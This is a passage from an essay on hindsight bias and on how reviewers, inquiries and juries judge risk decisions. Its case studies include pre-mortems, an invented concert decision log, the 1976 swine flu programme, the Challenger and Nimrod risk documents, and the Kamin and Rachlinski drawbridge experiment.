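Later work has been small or has lacked a comparison group. Peabody's master's thesis, *Improving Planning* (2017), at least had teams carry out the plans they had evaluated. Its 52 army cadets did six timed field exercises, half of them planned with a pre-mortem and half with a standard military method. There were only a handful of teams, so a modest effect would be hard to tell from luck. EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems that project teams at the Savannah River Site in South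 Carolina had held over almost eight years. The reviewers strongly favoured the technique, but their industry was already using it.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) describes ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project to make a computer game. On average, each team came up with 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as too many levels, but surprisingly few teams simplified their games in response.

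### Foresight without odds

Suppose a game comes out late because it had too many levels, and its makers' list of risks from the year before includes "too many levels". The list shows that they foresaw the problem, so a critic will say that they knew and went ahead anyway.

A pre-mortem that lists 18 possible causes of failure will often include the real one. If each cause independently has a 5% chance of sinking the project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is only 17%. Many teams would accept a 17% risk of failure and refuse a 60% one. The same list could describe either project, so a reviewer who has only the list can't tell whether the gamble was sensible or reckless.

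The pre-mortem list may not record what anyone believed. The leader told everybody to assume failure, so someone who wrote "it failed because the chief executive retired" was following instructions, not making a forecast. It would be unfair for an inquiry to quote that line as evidence under the belief standard. Doing so would also teach organisations that teams are safer from criticism if they never ask what could go wrong.

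The obvious remedy is to add probabilities. Klein's steps don't include any, and The Uncertainty Project, a website for people who make decisions in organisations, lists them as an optional step. Leaving them out of the session makes some sense, since an argument about whether a risk is 2% or 5% may silence someone who was already nervous about mentioning it. The team can put figures on the serious items afterwards, along with its reasons for accepting them. It should also keep the estimate it made before the session, because the exercise works by making failure feel certain, and people who have just spent half an hour explaining a failure may for a while think it more likely than it is.

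### A decision log entry

A decision log starts from the choice and not from its failure. Here is an invented example. Nora organises an open-air concert for a music society and has to decide whether to hire a marquee. That afternoon she writes this entry and emails it to the society's treasurer, so that there is a dated copy she can't alter:

> **Tuesday 5 May 2026.** We will hold the concert on Saturday 20 June in the open, without a marquee. If more than 5 mm of rain falls between 5 and 10 pm, we would cancel and refund the tickets, and the society would bear the whole £25,000 loss. We have £60,000 in reserve, and the committee has agreed that we may risk up to half. My best estimate of the chance of that much rain is 15%, because the nearest weather station recorded it on 6 of the last 40 evenings of 20 June, but the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 25%. The average loss from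 rain is therefore 0.15 × £25,000 = £3,750. That is less than the cost of either alternative: a marquee for £6,000, which we must order by tomorrow, or the school hall, which is half the size and would cost us £9,000 in ticket sales. I would change my mind if we could get a marquee for under £3,750 or if the chance of that much rain were above 24%. I expect a dry evening and a full field.

The marquee breaks even at 24%, since £6,000 is 24% of £25,000. The entry contains what a reviewer needs and took Nora perhaps twenty minutes.

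After a dry evening, the society is £6,000 better off than it would have been with a marquee, and Nora is tempted to say that she knew it would be fine. *Tackling the Monday Morning Quarterback* (Louie, Rajan and Sibley, 2007) reports that people tend to show hindsight bias about their own decisions when things go well ("I knew I would succeed") but not when they go badly. So Nora herself needs the entry most after a success. In it, she put the chance of rain at about one in seven. If one dry evening leads her to skip the marquee every year, whatever the price, she will be going beyond what her own reasoning supports.

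If there is a downpour, the society loses £25,000. Nora will probably feel that nobody could have foreseen it, but the committee may think it was predictable. Louie and colleagues found that people judging somebody else's decision usually show hindsight bias after both good and bad results. The committee can check the station's records. If there were 6 wet evenings in 40, 15% was a fair estimate from the evidence, and the decision was as reasonable as it would have been on a dry night. Including the new wet evening, the rate is 7 in 41, or 17%, which is still below 24%.

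The committee can still find fault with Nora's decision. The weather station might be in a drier valley, or the early years of its record might no longer be a good guide. She did not consider insurance against rain, which might have been cheaper than a marquee. And the top of her range, 25%, is just above the point where she said she would change her mind, so the choice was closer than her best estimate suggests. These are good criticisms, but they all apply equally after a dry evening, so a committee that would raise them only after a downpour is judging by the result.

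Checking Nora's calibration would take years of entries, and she would have to hand over all of them, not just the flattering ones.

### Reading the notes again

Whether a log like Nora's reduces hindsight bias depends on how people use it. Martin Davies (1987) had people read descriptions of psychology experiments without the results. Half of them also wrote down their thoughts, especially reasons each result might occur. Two weeks later he asked everyone how likely a result had been beforehand, and told some of them what it was. According to Hell and colleagues' summary, those who had written notes showed as much hindsight bias as those who had not.

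Davies had more success reducing the bias when he had people reread their own notes before they answered. He concluded that efforts to reduce it should concentrate on what happens after the outcome is known. This is consistent with the results from the students who forecast Nixon's trips, who had also written down their forecasts but never saw them again.

Hell and colleagues did find a benefit from writing alone. They asked 60 biology students 88 questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a hundred-mark banknote, and for half the questions the students also wrote a short reason ("as long as two forefingers"). The students learned the right answers either straight away or a week later, and then tried to recall their own. Across the conditions, their typical recollection had moved between 1% and 22% of the way towards the right answer, and it moved less where they had given a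 reason. Unlike Davies's subjects, these students had a definite number of their own to recall, which may explain why the results differed. They may also have spent longer on the questions that asked for a reason.

The advice for Nora's committee is to record reasons as well as figures, and to read the whole entry before anyone discusses the concert. This may not stop a member from rating Nora's decision lower because it rained, since none of these experiments tested ways to reduce outcome bias.

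### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of influenza, and tests suggested that several hundred others there had caught the same virus. It resembled a strain found in pigs, which scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic that killed about half a million Americans. The federal government's immunisation advisers met on 10 March. Three days later David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo in which he called widespread swine flu the following winter a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole population. Within days the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget office that, on current projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

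Vaccination began in October. It stopped in mid-December, after more than 40 million people had received the injection, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Later studies put the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases. The pandemic never came, and many people have called the programme a fiasco ever since.

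Mathews's successor asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out how the decision was made. They asked the advisers what odds of a pandemic each had privately had in mind, and their book *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) reports answers from about 2% to about 20%. The advisers had not written these figures down because they regarded them as hunches, not science. So "strong possibility" in Sencer's memo stood for odds anywhere in that range, and by the time the warning reached the budget office, the phrase had become "will".

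The missing figures would have mattered to the decision. The table multiplies both ends of the private range by about 34,000 deaths, the American toll of the mild 1968 pandemic, and by the million deaths in Mathews's letter.

| Chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths, if mild | Expected deaths, if as bad as Mathews feared |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 680 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 6,800 | 200,000 |

The highest figure is almost 300 times the lowest. Making the vaccine looks like a reasonable precaution over most of this range, even though no vaccine would have prevented every death. Vaccinating the whole country before a second outbreak appeared anywhere is harder to defend. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited, but it might then have started too late if the virus spread fast. To choose between these options, officials needed estimates of the odds of a pandemic, its likely severity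 and the time they would have to react.

At least one adviser, Russell Alexander, leaned towards stockpiling the vaccine. He asked what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating everyone and did not get a clear answer. A log entry like Nora's would have had a line for that evidence.

Neustadt and Fineberg's range is the best evidence of what the advisers believed, but they collected it after everyone knew that no pandemic had come. If the advisers' memories had shifted towards the outcome, their real estimates in March 1976 were higher than the ones they gave later, and the programme was more reasonable than it looks. But Fischhoff and Beyth found only a weak shift for events that did not happen. The advisers also had a motive to give a low figure, which made them look like good forecasters, and a motive to give a high one, which made their advice look sensible. An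 adviser who remembered 2% may have thought 2% at the time, or 10%, and no document from the meeting shows which.

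## Was the estimate sincere and well founded? The Space Shuttle and the Nimrod aircraft

The swine flu advisers wrote down no odds, but NASA, the American space agency, had several written figures for the chance of losing a Space Shuttle. The highest was about a thousand times the lowest. The figures could not all have been well founded, and some of the people who quoted them may not have believed them. Premise 4 requires an estimate to be sincere and well founded, and a reader cannot establish either from the document alone.

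### Who gave which figure

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures, and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

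For the three main engines alone, Feynman noted who held which figure:

| Who | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The disagreement wasn't simply between engineers and managers, since Rocketdyne's engineers were much more optimistic than Marshall's. Feynman made his own estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that is a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Three engines raise the risk, but the crew could survive some failures, so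 he put the risk for all three together at no less than 1 in 500. Known faults that nobody had yet fixed added to that risk.

NASA produced estimates for the whole vehicle largely because it had to. The Shuttle was going to launch Galileo, a Jupiter-bound spacecraft with a plutonium power supply, and a presidential directive required a safety review before any launch of nuclear material. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch, traces the studies that followed.

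The J. H. Wiggins Company published the first between 1979 and 1982. Its author noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The committee overseeing the contract decided that this record was too pessimistic, because it included motors 10 to 20 years old, and chose to assume 1 in 1,000 for each booster. It then added a second figure, 1 in 10,000, to reflect improvements made so that the boosters could carry people. The study put the overall risk of losing a Shuttle during launch between those same two numbers. (Two boosters at 1 in 1,000 each would already fail about once in 500 launches, so even the upper figure looks too low on the committee's own assumption.)

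In 1983 Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier reviewed this work in a Teledyne Energy Systems study for the Air Force. They criticized the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and found no quantitative justification for it. From the launch records, they estimated a booster failure rate of around 1 in 100. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) give Weatherwax's figure as 1 in 35, perhaps for the whole vehicle rather than one booster.

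NASA's Johnson Space Center published its own analysis in 1985, in which it went through worksheets of possible failures and gave each a probability level. A fracture in a booster's case or joints, which is close to what destroyed *Challenger*, got level 2. A separate table defined level 2 as 1 in 100,000, or "so unlikely, it can be assumed that this hazard will not be experienced". So in this document the famous figure was the label of a category and applied to one kind of failure, although managers quoted the same number for the engines and for the vehicle.

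Five weeks after the accident, a congressional committee asked NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, about the odds. He thought 1 in 1,000 was "probably a little pessimistic" and said the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He said the number came from engineering judgment in reviewing the design, because NASA did not think it had a statistical database. A design objective is what the builders hope to achieve, and a NASA task group had already written in 1969 that it was desirable for the Shuttle to be as safe as a commercial jet.

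### What the evidence supported before the accident

The estimate of 1 in 100,000 could be faulted without knowing about the accident. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature rockets might fail only once in 50 flights, and that very careful selection of parts and inspection might get the rate below 1 in 100. He thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time. Because the Shuttle flew with two boosters, its chance of a booster failure was roughly double the rate for a single rocket.

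NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people. In 1985 they wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The 24 Shuttle flights without a loss, which the managers could also cite, hardly help in choosing between their estimate and the engineers'. If the risk on each flight were 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights would be 0.99²⁴, or 79%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would be almost 100%. The successes were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' figure as on the engineers'.

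Some of those flights had also brought back damaged O-rings. On one, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring would still seal with a cut three times as deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. He argued that the bridge has no safety factor, even though it still stands, because the designers had not expected any crack. Engineers had also fitted a formula to the erosion, but the measurements it was based on differed from the fitted curve by up to a factor of two in either direction. The strength of the gas jet was also uncertain.

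Long after the accident, NASA estimated how dangerous those early flights had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used knowledge from 30 years of flying to calculate the risk at different points in the programme, and found that it did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper account that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with *Challenger*'s final flight. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a slightly lower figure, 1 in 12, for the first flight.

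The Shuttle's programme manager in 2011, John Shannon, commented that "there was no way to know at the time". He was partly right. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the calculation what NASA had learned from its two lost Shuttles, *Challenger* and later *Columbia*, and concluded that the real risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would then have predicted. If the real risk was 1 in 10, such an analysis would have given about 1 in 50:

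| | Risk of losing the Shuttle on *Challenger*'s last flight |
|---|---|
| Management's figure | 1 in 100,000 |
| What the evidence of the time supported | Roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 |
| NASA's estimate in hindsight | About 1 in 10 |

It would be unfair to blame the managers for missing the last figure, which is only a model's output and depends on knowledge gained from the accidents. Even careful estimators tend to miss dangers in a new system. Benjamin and colleagues find that the total risk in early flights was about three times the known risk for the Atlas rocket, and about ten times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets. But the managers' figure was too low by a factor of at least a thousand on evidence they already had, so it fails the evidence standard regardless of what happened on 28 January.

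### Did the managers believe it?

Feynman offered two explanations for the official figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would imply an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers. The written numbers fit both explanations equally well. Silveira's testimony is slight evidence that the managers were sincere, because he defended the figure after the accident, when it would have been easier to retreat from it. But he may also have been defending the agency.

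The decision to launch raised the same question. The evening before, freezing weather was forecast. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation by telephone, and Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and reversed it. Many people concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly gambled with seven lives.

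The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had previously studied corporate misconduct, expected to find something like that when she began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She read NASA's memos and launch-review papers and the investigators' interviews with those involved. Some of what had looked like rule-breaking turned out to be ordinary procedure. For instance, Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, had waived a formal launch constraint on the joint for six flights in a row, but NASA's rules allowed such waivers, and he had recorded them.

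Vaughan found a repeated sequence in the papers. Engineers analysed unexpected O-ring damage from a flight, decided it was within tolerable limits and recorded the risk as acceptable, and the Shuttle flew again. The next time, similar damage was no longer unexpected, and somewhat worse damage seemed like a small increase. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. No single step required anyone to believe they were gambling with a crew. In an August 1985 presentation to NASA headquarters, Thiokol described the lack of a good secondary seal in the joint as most critical, but also judged it safe to keep flying if the joints passed a leak check.

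Feynman had found the same drift in the main engines, which had not failed as the O-rings had, so hindsight does not colour this example. The original rule allowed an engine to run for half the time that two samples had survived on test. When inspectors found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Officials defended this as conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Later NASA stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades. The drift was not universal, however, as Feynman highly praised NASA's checks on the Shuttle's computer software.

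Critics have objected that Vaughan's explanation excuses powerful people. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, argued in 1999 that she had substituted culture for power, since managers who wanted to launch had overruled engineers who didn't. But Vaughan's account does include schedule pressure, which she traced in *The Trickle-Down Effect* (1997) to decisions by Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders, who promised cheap and frequent flights without the money to provide them. She argued that by the 1980s people lower down took the schedule for granted, so it affected what they thought was reasonable without their having to set safety aside. She holds those leaders responsible and regards the accident as preventable.

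The final evening is harder to explain as gradual drift. The engineers objected openly, and their managers reversed the recommendation without any new data. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned in a memo six months earlier of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and he later testified that he and his colleagues had in effect been asked to prove that the launch was unsafe. Vaughan replies that NASA managers were applying their usual standard of demanding quantitative data for any engineering claim. The engineers' case was weak by that standard, because their own charts showed gas leaking past the rings on a flight at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F. Boisjoly said he could not quantify his concern and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Vaughan's reply explains why the managers could sincerely have been unconvinced, but it doesn't show that they were right to treat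 missing data as a reason to launch.

The official papers also may not show what their writers believed. Any component whose failure could kill the crew needed a waiver before it could fly, and a review published by the National Academies describes the written "retention rationale", the reasons for keeping such a part, as the primary input to those decisions. People wrote these rationales to get Shuttles approved for flight, so both sincere and cynical writers would be expected to sound confident. Vaughan is less likely to be misled by this than someone who read only the official papers, because she could compare them with memos and interviews. On her reading, even the engineers who worried most about the joint had gone along with flying until that last evening.

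If Vaughan is right, the managers who approved the launch probably pass the belief standard, but Feynman's criticism of the "safety factor of three" shows that they still fail the evidence standard. They resemble Grant, the patient who honestly believed his risk was 8% because he had ignored his surgeon's letter. Vaughan's evidence is about the joint, though, and is much less useful for judging whether anyone believed the estimate of 1 in 100,000.

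### The Apollo estimate

NASA demanded numbers from Thiokol's engineers that evening, but it had long avoided collecting the kind of data needed to produce them. IEEE Spectrum partly explains why with an account from Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer in the Apollo days. NASA had hired General Electric to calculate the probability of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely, and the answer was "less than 5 percent". The head of NASA thought that making the numbers public could do irreparable harm, so he disbanded the effort. "We studiously stayed away from [numerical risk assessment] as a result," Cohen said.

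Cohen's account is a recollection from about two decades later, with the usual weaknesses. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) also write that pessimistic estimates during Apollo discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, goes further and blames the Shuttle's dangerous design on NASA's decision to drop such analysis. Neither is clearly independent of Cohen's account, so all three may come from one source. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, confirms the change of policy in the article that contains Cohen's account: "That's when we threw all that garbage out and got down to work."

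The estimate was probably far too pessimistic. Apollo crews attempted seven landings and made six, and all of them came home. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of six or more successes in seven would be about one in ten million. Engineers may have improved the spacecraft substantially after the study, but NASA had some reason to distrust the method. Standard failure rates had proved pessimistic for crewed spaceflight, according to the 1985 Johnson paper. That distrust would have been a reason to ask General Electric for its assumptions and correct them. But Cohen's account is about publicity, and by ending the work NASA also lost the means of finding out what was wrong with it.

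NASA then relied on a qualitative method in which engineers listed the ways each part could fail and ranked them by their worst consequence, without estimating how likely they were. Managers preferred this for several reasons. They thought the testing needed to verify a small probability was impractical, and one official said that tracking how long each component had run was expensive and "a big bookkeeping problem". Elisabeth Paté-Cornell told IEEE Spectrum that engineers traditionally handle reliability with safety factors, and that proud designers might take a failure probability as an insult. Political fear was also stronger in the 1970s than during Apollo, because the Shuttle had many opponents in Washington. Companies also worry about lawsuits, since American juries have sometimes punished them for putting a number on a risk.

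Those reasons reinforced one another. NASA did not believe in the technique, so it didn't gather the data, and without the data its officials could say that only engineering judgment was available. Despite its policy, NASA still gave a number when the law required one for Galileo. It put the risk at 1 in 100,000, with no failure data to check that figure against.

### The Nimrod safety case

Twenty years after *Challenger*, the Royal Air Force lost an aircraft that had been declared safe in a long and expensive document. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published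 his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod dated from the 1960s and had flown for decades without a safety case. A safety case was meant to identify, classify and mitigate potentially catastrophic hazards before they could cause an accident, according to the Haddon-Cave Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

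Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, describes how the Nimrod safety case went wrong. The MOD outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturer. None of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took part, and very few knew that the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire later started, although fuel and pipes at 400 degrees lay close together there.

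Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the Review's summary, reports that the manufacturer left the hazard assessment unfinished, with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard, H73, was eventually given the wrong rating, "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that at the inquest Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the MOD's project team, conceded mistakes in the hazard assessment and called the position of the fuel couplings beside a hot pipe a fundamental design flaw.

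Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that the people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already knew. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes this as an exercise in documentation when analysis was needed.

The assumption may have been sincere, but it was poorly founded. Although thirty years of flying is better evidence than 24 Shuttle launches, it was evidence about a different situation. The aircraft were now older and leaking more, the RAF was flying them harder over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and they now had equipment for refuelling in the air. The fleet had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard leaks as normal.

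Haddon-Cave was writing after 14 people had died, and some of his language reflects hindsight, as when he calls the aircraft "manifestly" unsafe and the loss "inevitable". His claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the fire is plausible but can't be checked. The stronger criticisms would hold even if XV230 had landed safely, because a reviewer in March 2005 could have counted the open hazards, asked who at Kinloss had seen the safety case and noticed the missing fire suppression.

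### Signs of a document written for defence

The engine driver's statement in *Palmer v. Hoffman* was easy to suspect, because he gave it after a crash to people preparing for a dispute. A risk assessment written beforehand looks more innocent, yet its author may also be writing mainly to satisfy a regulator, a customer or a future inquiry. The Shuttle and the Nimrod suggest what a reviewer can look for:

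| Sign | Space Shuttle | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|
| The answer came before the analysis | The estimate equalled the design objective | Those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" |
| The authors set aside awkward history | A committee replaced the boosters' record with an assumption | Past fuel leaks raised no alarm |
| Those closest to the machine disagree or are absent | Marshall's engineers put the engine risk over 300 times higher than management | Kinloss had no part in it |
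| The conclusion is firmer than the contents | Officials found a "safety factor" in damage they did not understand | 40% of the hazards were still open |
| Nobody used the document to decide anything | Hazard analyses had no route into decisions to waive rules | It sat unread by the people who flew and repaired the aircraft |

A 1988 National Research Council review, as summarised by IEEE Spectrum, described a NASA flow chart in which arrows led into the box for hazard analysis but none led from it to the approval of waivers.

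Haddon-Cave borrows another sign, the "apologetic" safety case, from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. The writer of such a case admits that something does not quite work as intended, but looks for an argument that this is fine in order to avoid an expensive or embarrassing redesign. NASA's treatment of the eroded O-rings is a good example.

Length and polish are poor signs of quality. Haddon-Cave found that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor". He was also wary of the large diagrams in many safety cases, in which boxes of evidence support a claim at the top. That claim is normally that the system is safe, so the person filling in the other boxes looks for supporting evidence from the start.

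None of these signs proves that anybody lied, because an honest but overconfident author will leave most of them too, and such authors are probably more common than liars. To show insincerity, a reviewer needs something the author wrote or said for a different audience, such as a private memo with a higher number. The signs are better evidence that an estimate was badly founded, which is enough for the evidence standard.

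### Why Haddon-Cave would keep safety cases

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable", and he recommended that the MOD keep them. He complained that people had stopped using them to think. He wanted the armed services to write their own, with a major role for those who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to keep them short and up to date. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers rather than the conclusion. John McDermid and Kelly, whose concerns he shared, similarly proposed that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should point out where it still needs work. According to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement that December, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The military's later manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, distinguishes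 the safety case from the report that describes it.

Even the Nimrod case gives his position some support. We know about the open hazards and the wrong rating of H73 because somebody had to list the hazards. If the MOD had relied on the general feeling that the aircraft was safe, Haddon-Cave would have had far less to examine, and no one could have caught the error before the fire.

The same faults keep returning. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began publishing its reports in 2001, had heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote them, and that auditors checked the paper trail but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Work on the Nimrod safety case began that same year. Official guidance creates some of the incentives for such documents. The MOD gives several reasons for having safety cases, and a sensible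 one is that a written record preserves what staff knew after they move on. Another is that common law gives written evidence more weight than verbal testimony, which makes a written assessment essential for meeting legal obligations. An author who takes this legal reason seriously will write with a courtroom in mind, and may be reluctant to leave a hazard marked "Open" even when that is the honest entry.

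## Do juries, courts and inquiries judge by the record?

Someone who writes a risk assessment with a courtroom in mind expects the court to judge by it, and Premise 5 assumes that every reviewer will. Roese and Vohs note that the law in many countries lets courts judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted, which is close to the evidence standard. But raters who know the odds still rate a decision lower when it ends badly, and jurors could do the same even with a written assessment in front of them.

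### The same evidence before and after a flood

American negligence law often uses a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Someone who failed to take a precaution was negligent if its cost, *B*, was less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss it would cause. *P* should be the probability as it looked beforehand, but a jury always applies the formula after the accident.

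Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people who know an outcome can recover its earlier probability. They played 76 Stanford students half an hour of recorded testimony, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris might catch under the bridge and flood the land upstream. An operator to watch the river and raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. Hiring the operator therefore made sense only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

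One group of students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before the decision. The others heard it as a trial in which the city had not hired a winter operator, a barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing the city. The same actors gave almost identical testimony in both versions. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years. All the students received a memo in which the city's disaster commission listed flooding among the bridge's hazards and recommended that the city consider a winter operator.

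| Group | Students | Would hire the operator, or held the city liable |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing, before the flood | 25 | 24% |
| Trial, after the flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| Trial, with an extra warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

The planners and the jurors read the same memo, written before the flood. Three-quarters of the planners made the choice that most of the jurors later called negligent, so reading the memo did not give the jurors the planners' view of the risk.

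The probabilities they wrote down suggest that the flood moved people from one side of the 10% line to the other, rather than raising everybody's estimate by a few points. Planners who wanted an operator put the yearly risk at 15.9% on average, while those who didn't put it at 7.0%. Jurors who held the city liable averaged 17.8%, and those who didn't averaged 6.5%. Kamin and Rachlinski think people may have chosen a side first and a number afterwards.

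The students did not deliberate as a jury would, and nobody told those acting as jurors that the bakery had the burden of proof, which may have made the gap larger than it would be at a real trial. Kamin and Rachlinski also allow that the planners could be the biased group, since people may underestimate the risk of something that has not yet happened. Even then, the city would lose in court over a choice that most people in its position would have made.

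### Telling jurors to ignore the outcome

Both trial groups heard the usual legal instruction to judge the probability on the information available when the city decided. In the third group, the judge also said that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked the students to think of all the ways events could have gone differently, and the defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come. The share who held the city liable was less than two percentage points lower than in the other trial group. But with about 25 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction of 20 points, so it doesn't show that such warnings are useless.

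Kamin and Rachlinski list experiments in which hindsight bias did not fall when researchers urged people to try harder, rewarded them for unbiased answers or explained the bias to them. The bias fell somewhat when people had to do something specific, such as state reasons why another outcome could have occurred, whereas the Stanford students only had to think about other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that makes jurors write the alternatives down, but they did not test one. Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington reported in 1998 that mock jurors showed less hindsight bias when the defence lawyer's closing speech warned them against it, so a well-worded warning in court may help.

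A more reliable method is to keep the outcome from jurors until they have decided whether the defendant was careless. American courts often split trials, but they do so to separate liability from damages, not to hide the accident. Jurors in a negligence case can also guess that something went wrong. Hiding the outcome would not always be right, either. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that judges should weigh an outcome's value as evidence against its potential to prejudice the jury.

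### Companies that put a price on safety

Jurors can also read a record carefully and punish the defendant for having written it. The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* repeats the popular account, in which Ford rejected an $11 safety change to each car on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis.

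The analysis did exist. Ford's staff assumed that a design change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, and valued these at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each, or $49.5 million in total. Changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would have cost $137.5 million. But Gary Schwartz, a law professor who went back to the documents in 1991, found that Ford had prepared the paper for the federal safety regulator. It dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, covered all cars and light trucks sold in America, and used the regulator's own figure of $200,000 per death. The judge in the most famous Pinto trial kept the paper from the jury. After seeing other evidence that Ford had passed over cheap fixes, the jury still awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. The story is therefore wrong about what Ford did with the analysis, but it is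 good evidence of how the public reacts to one.

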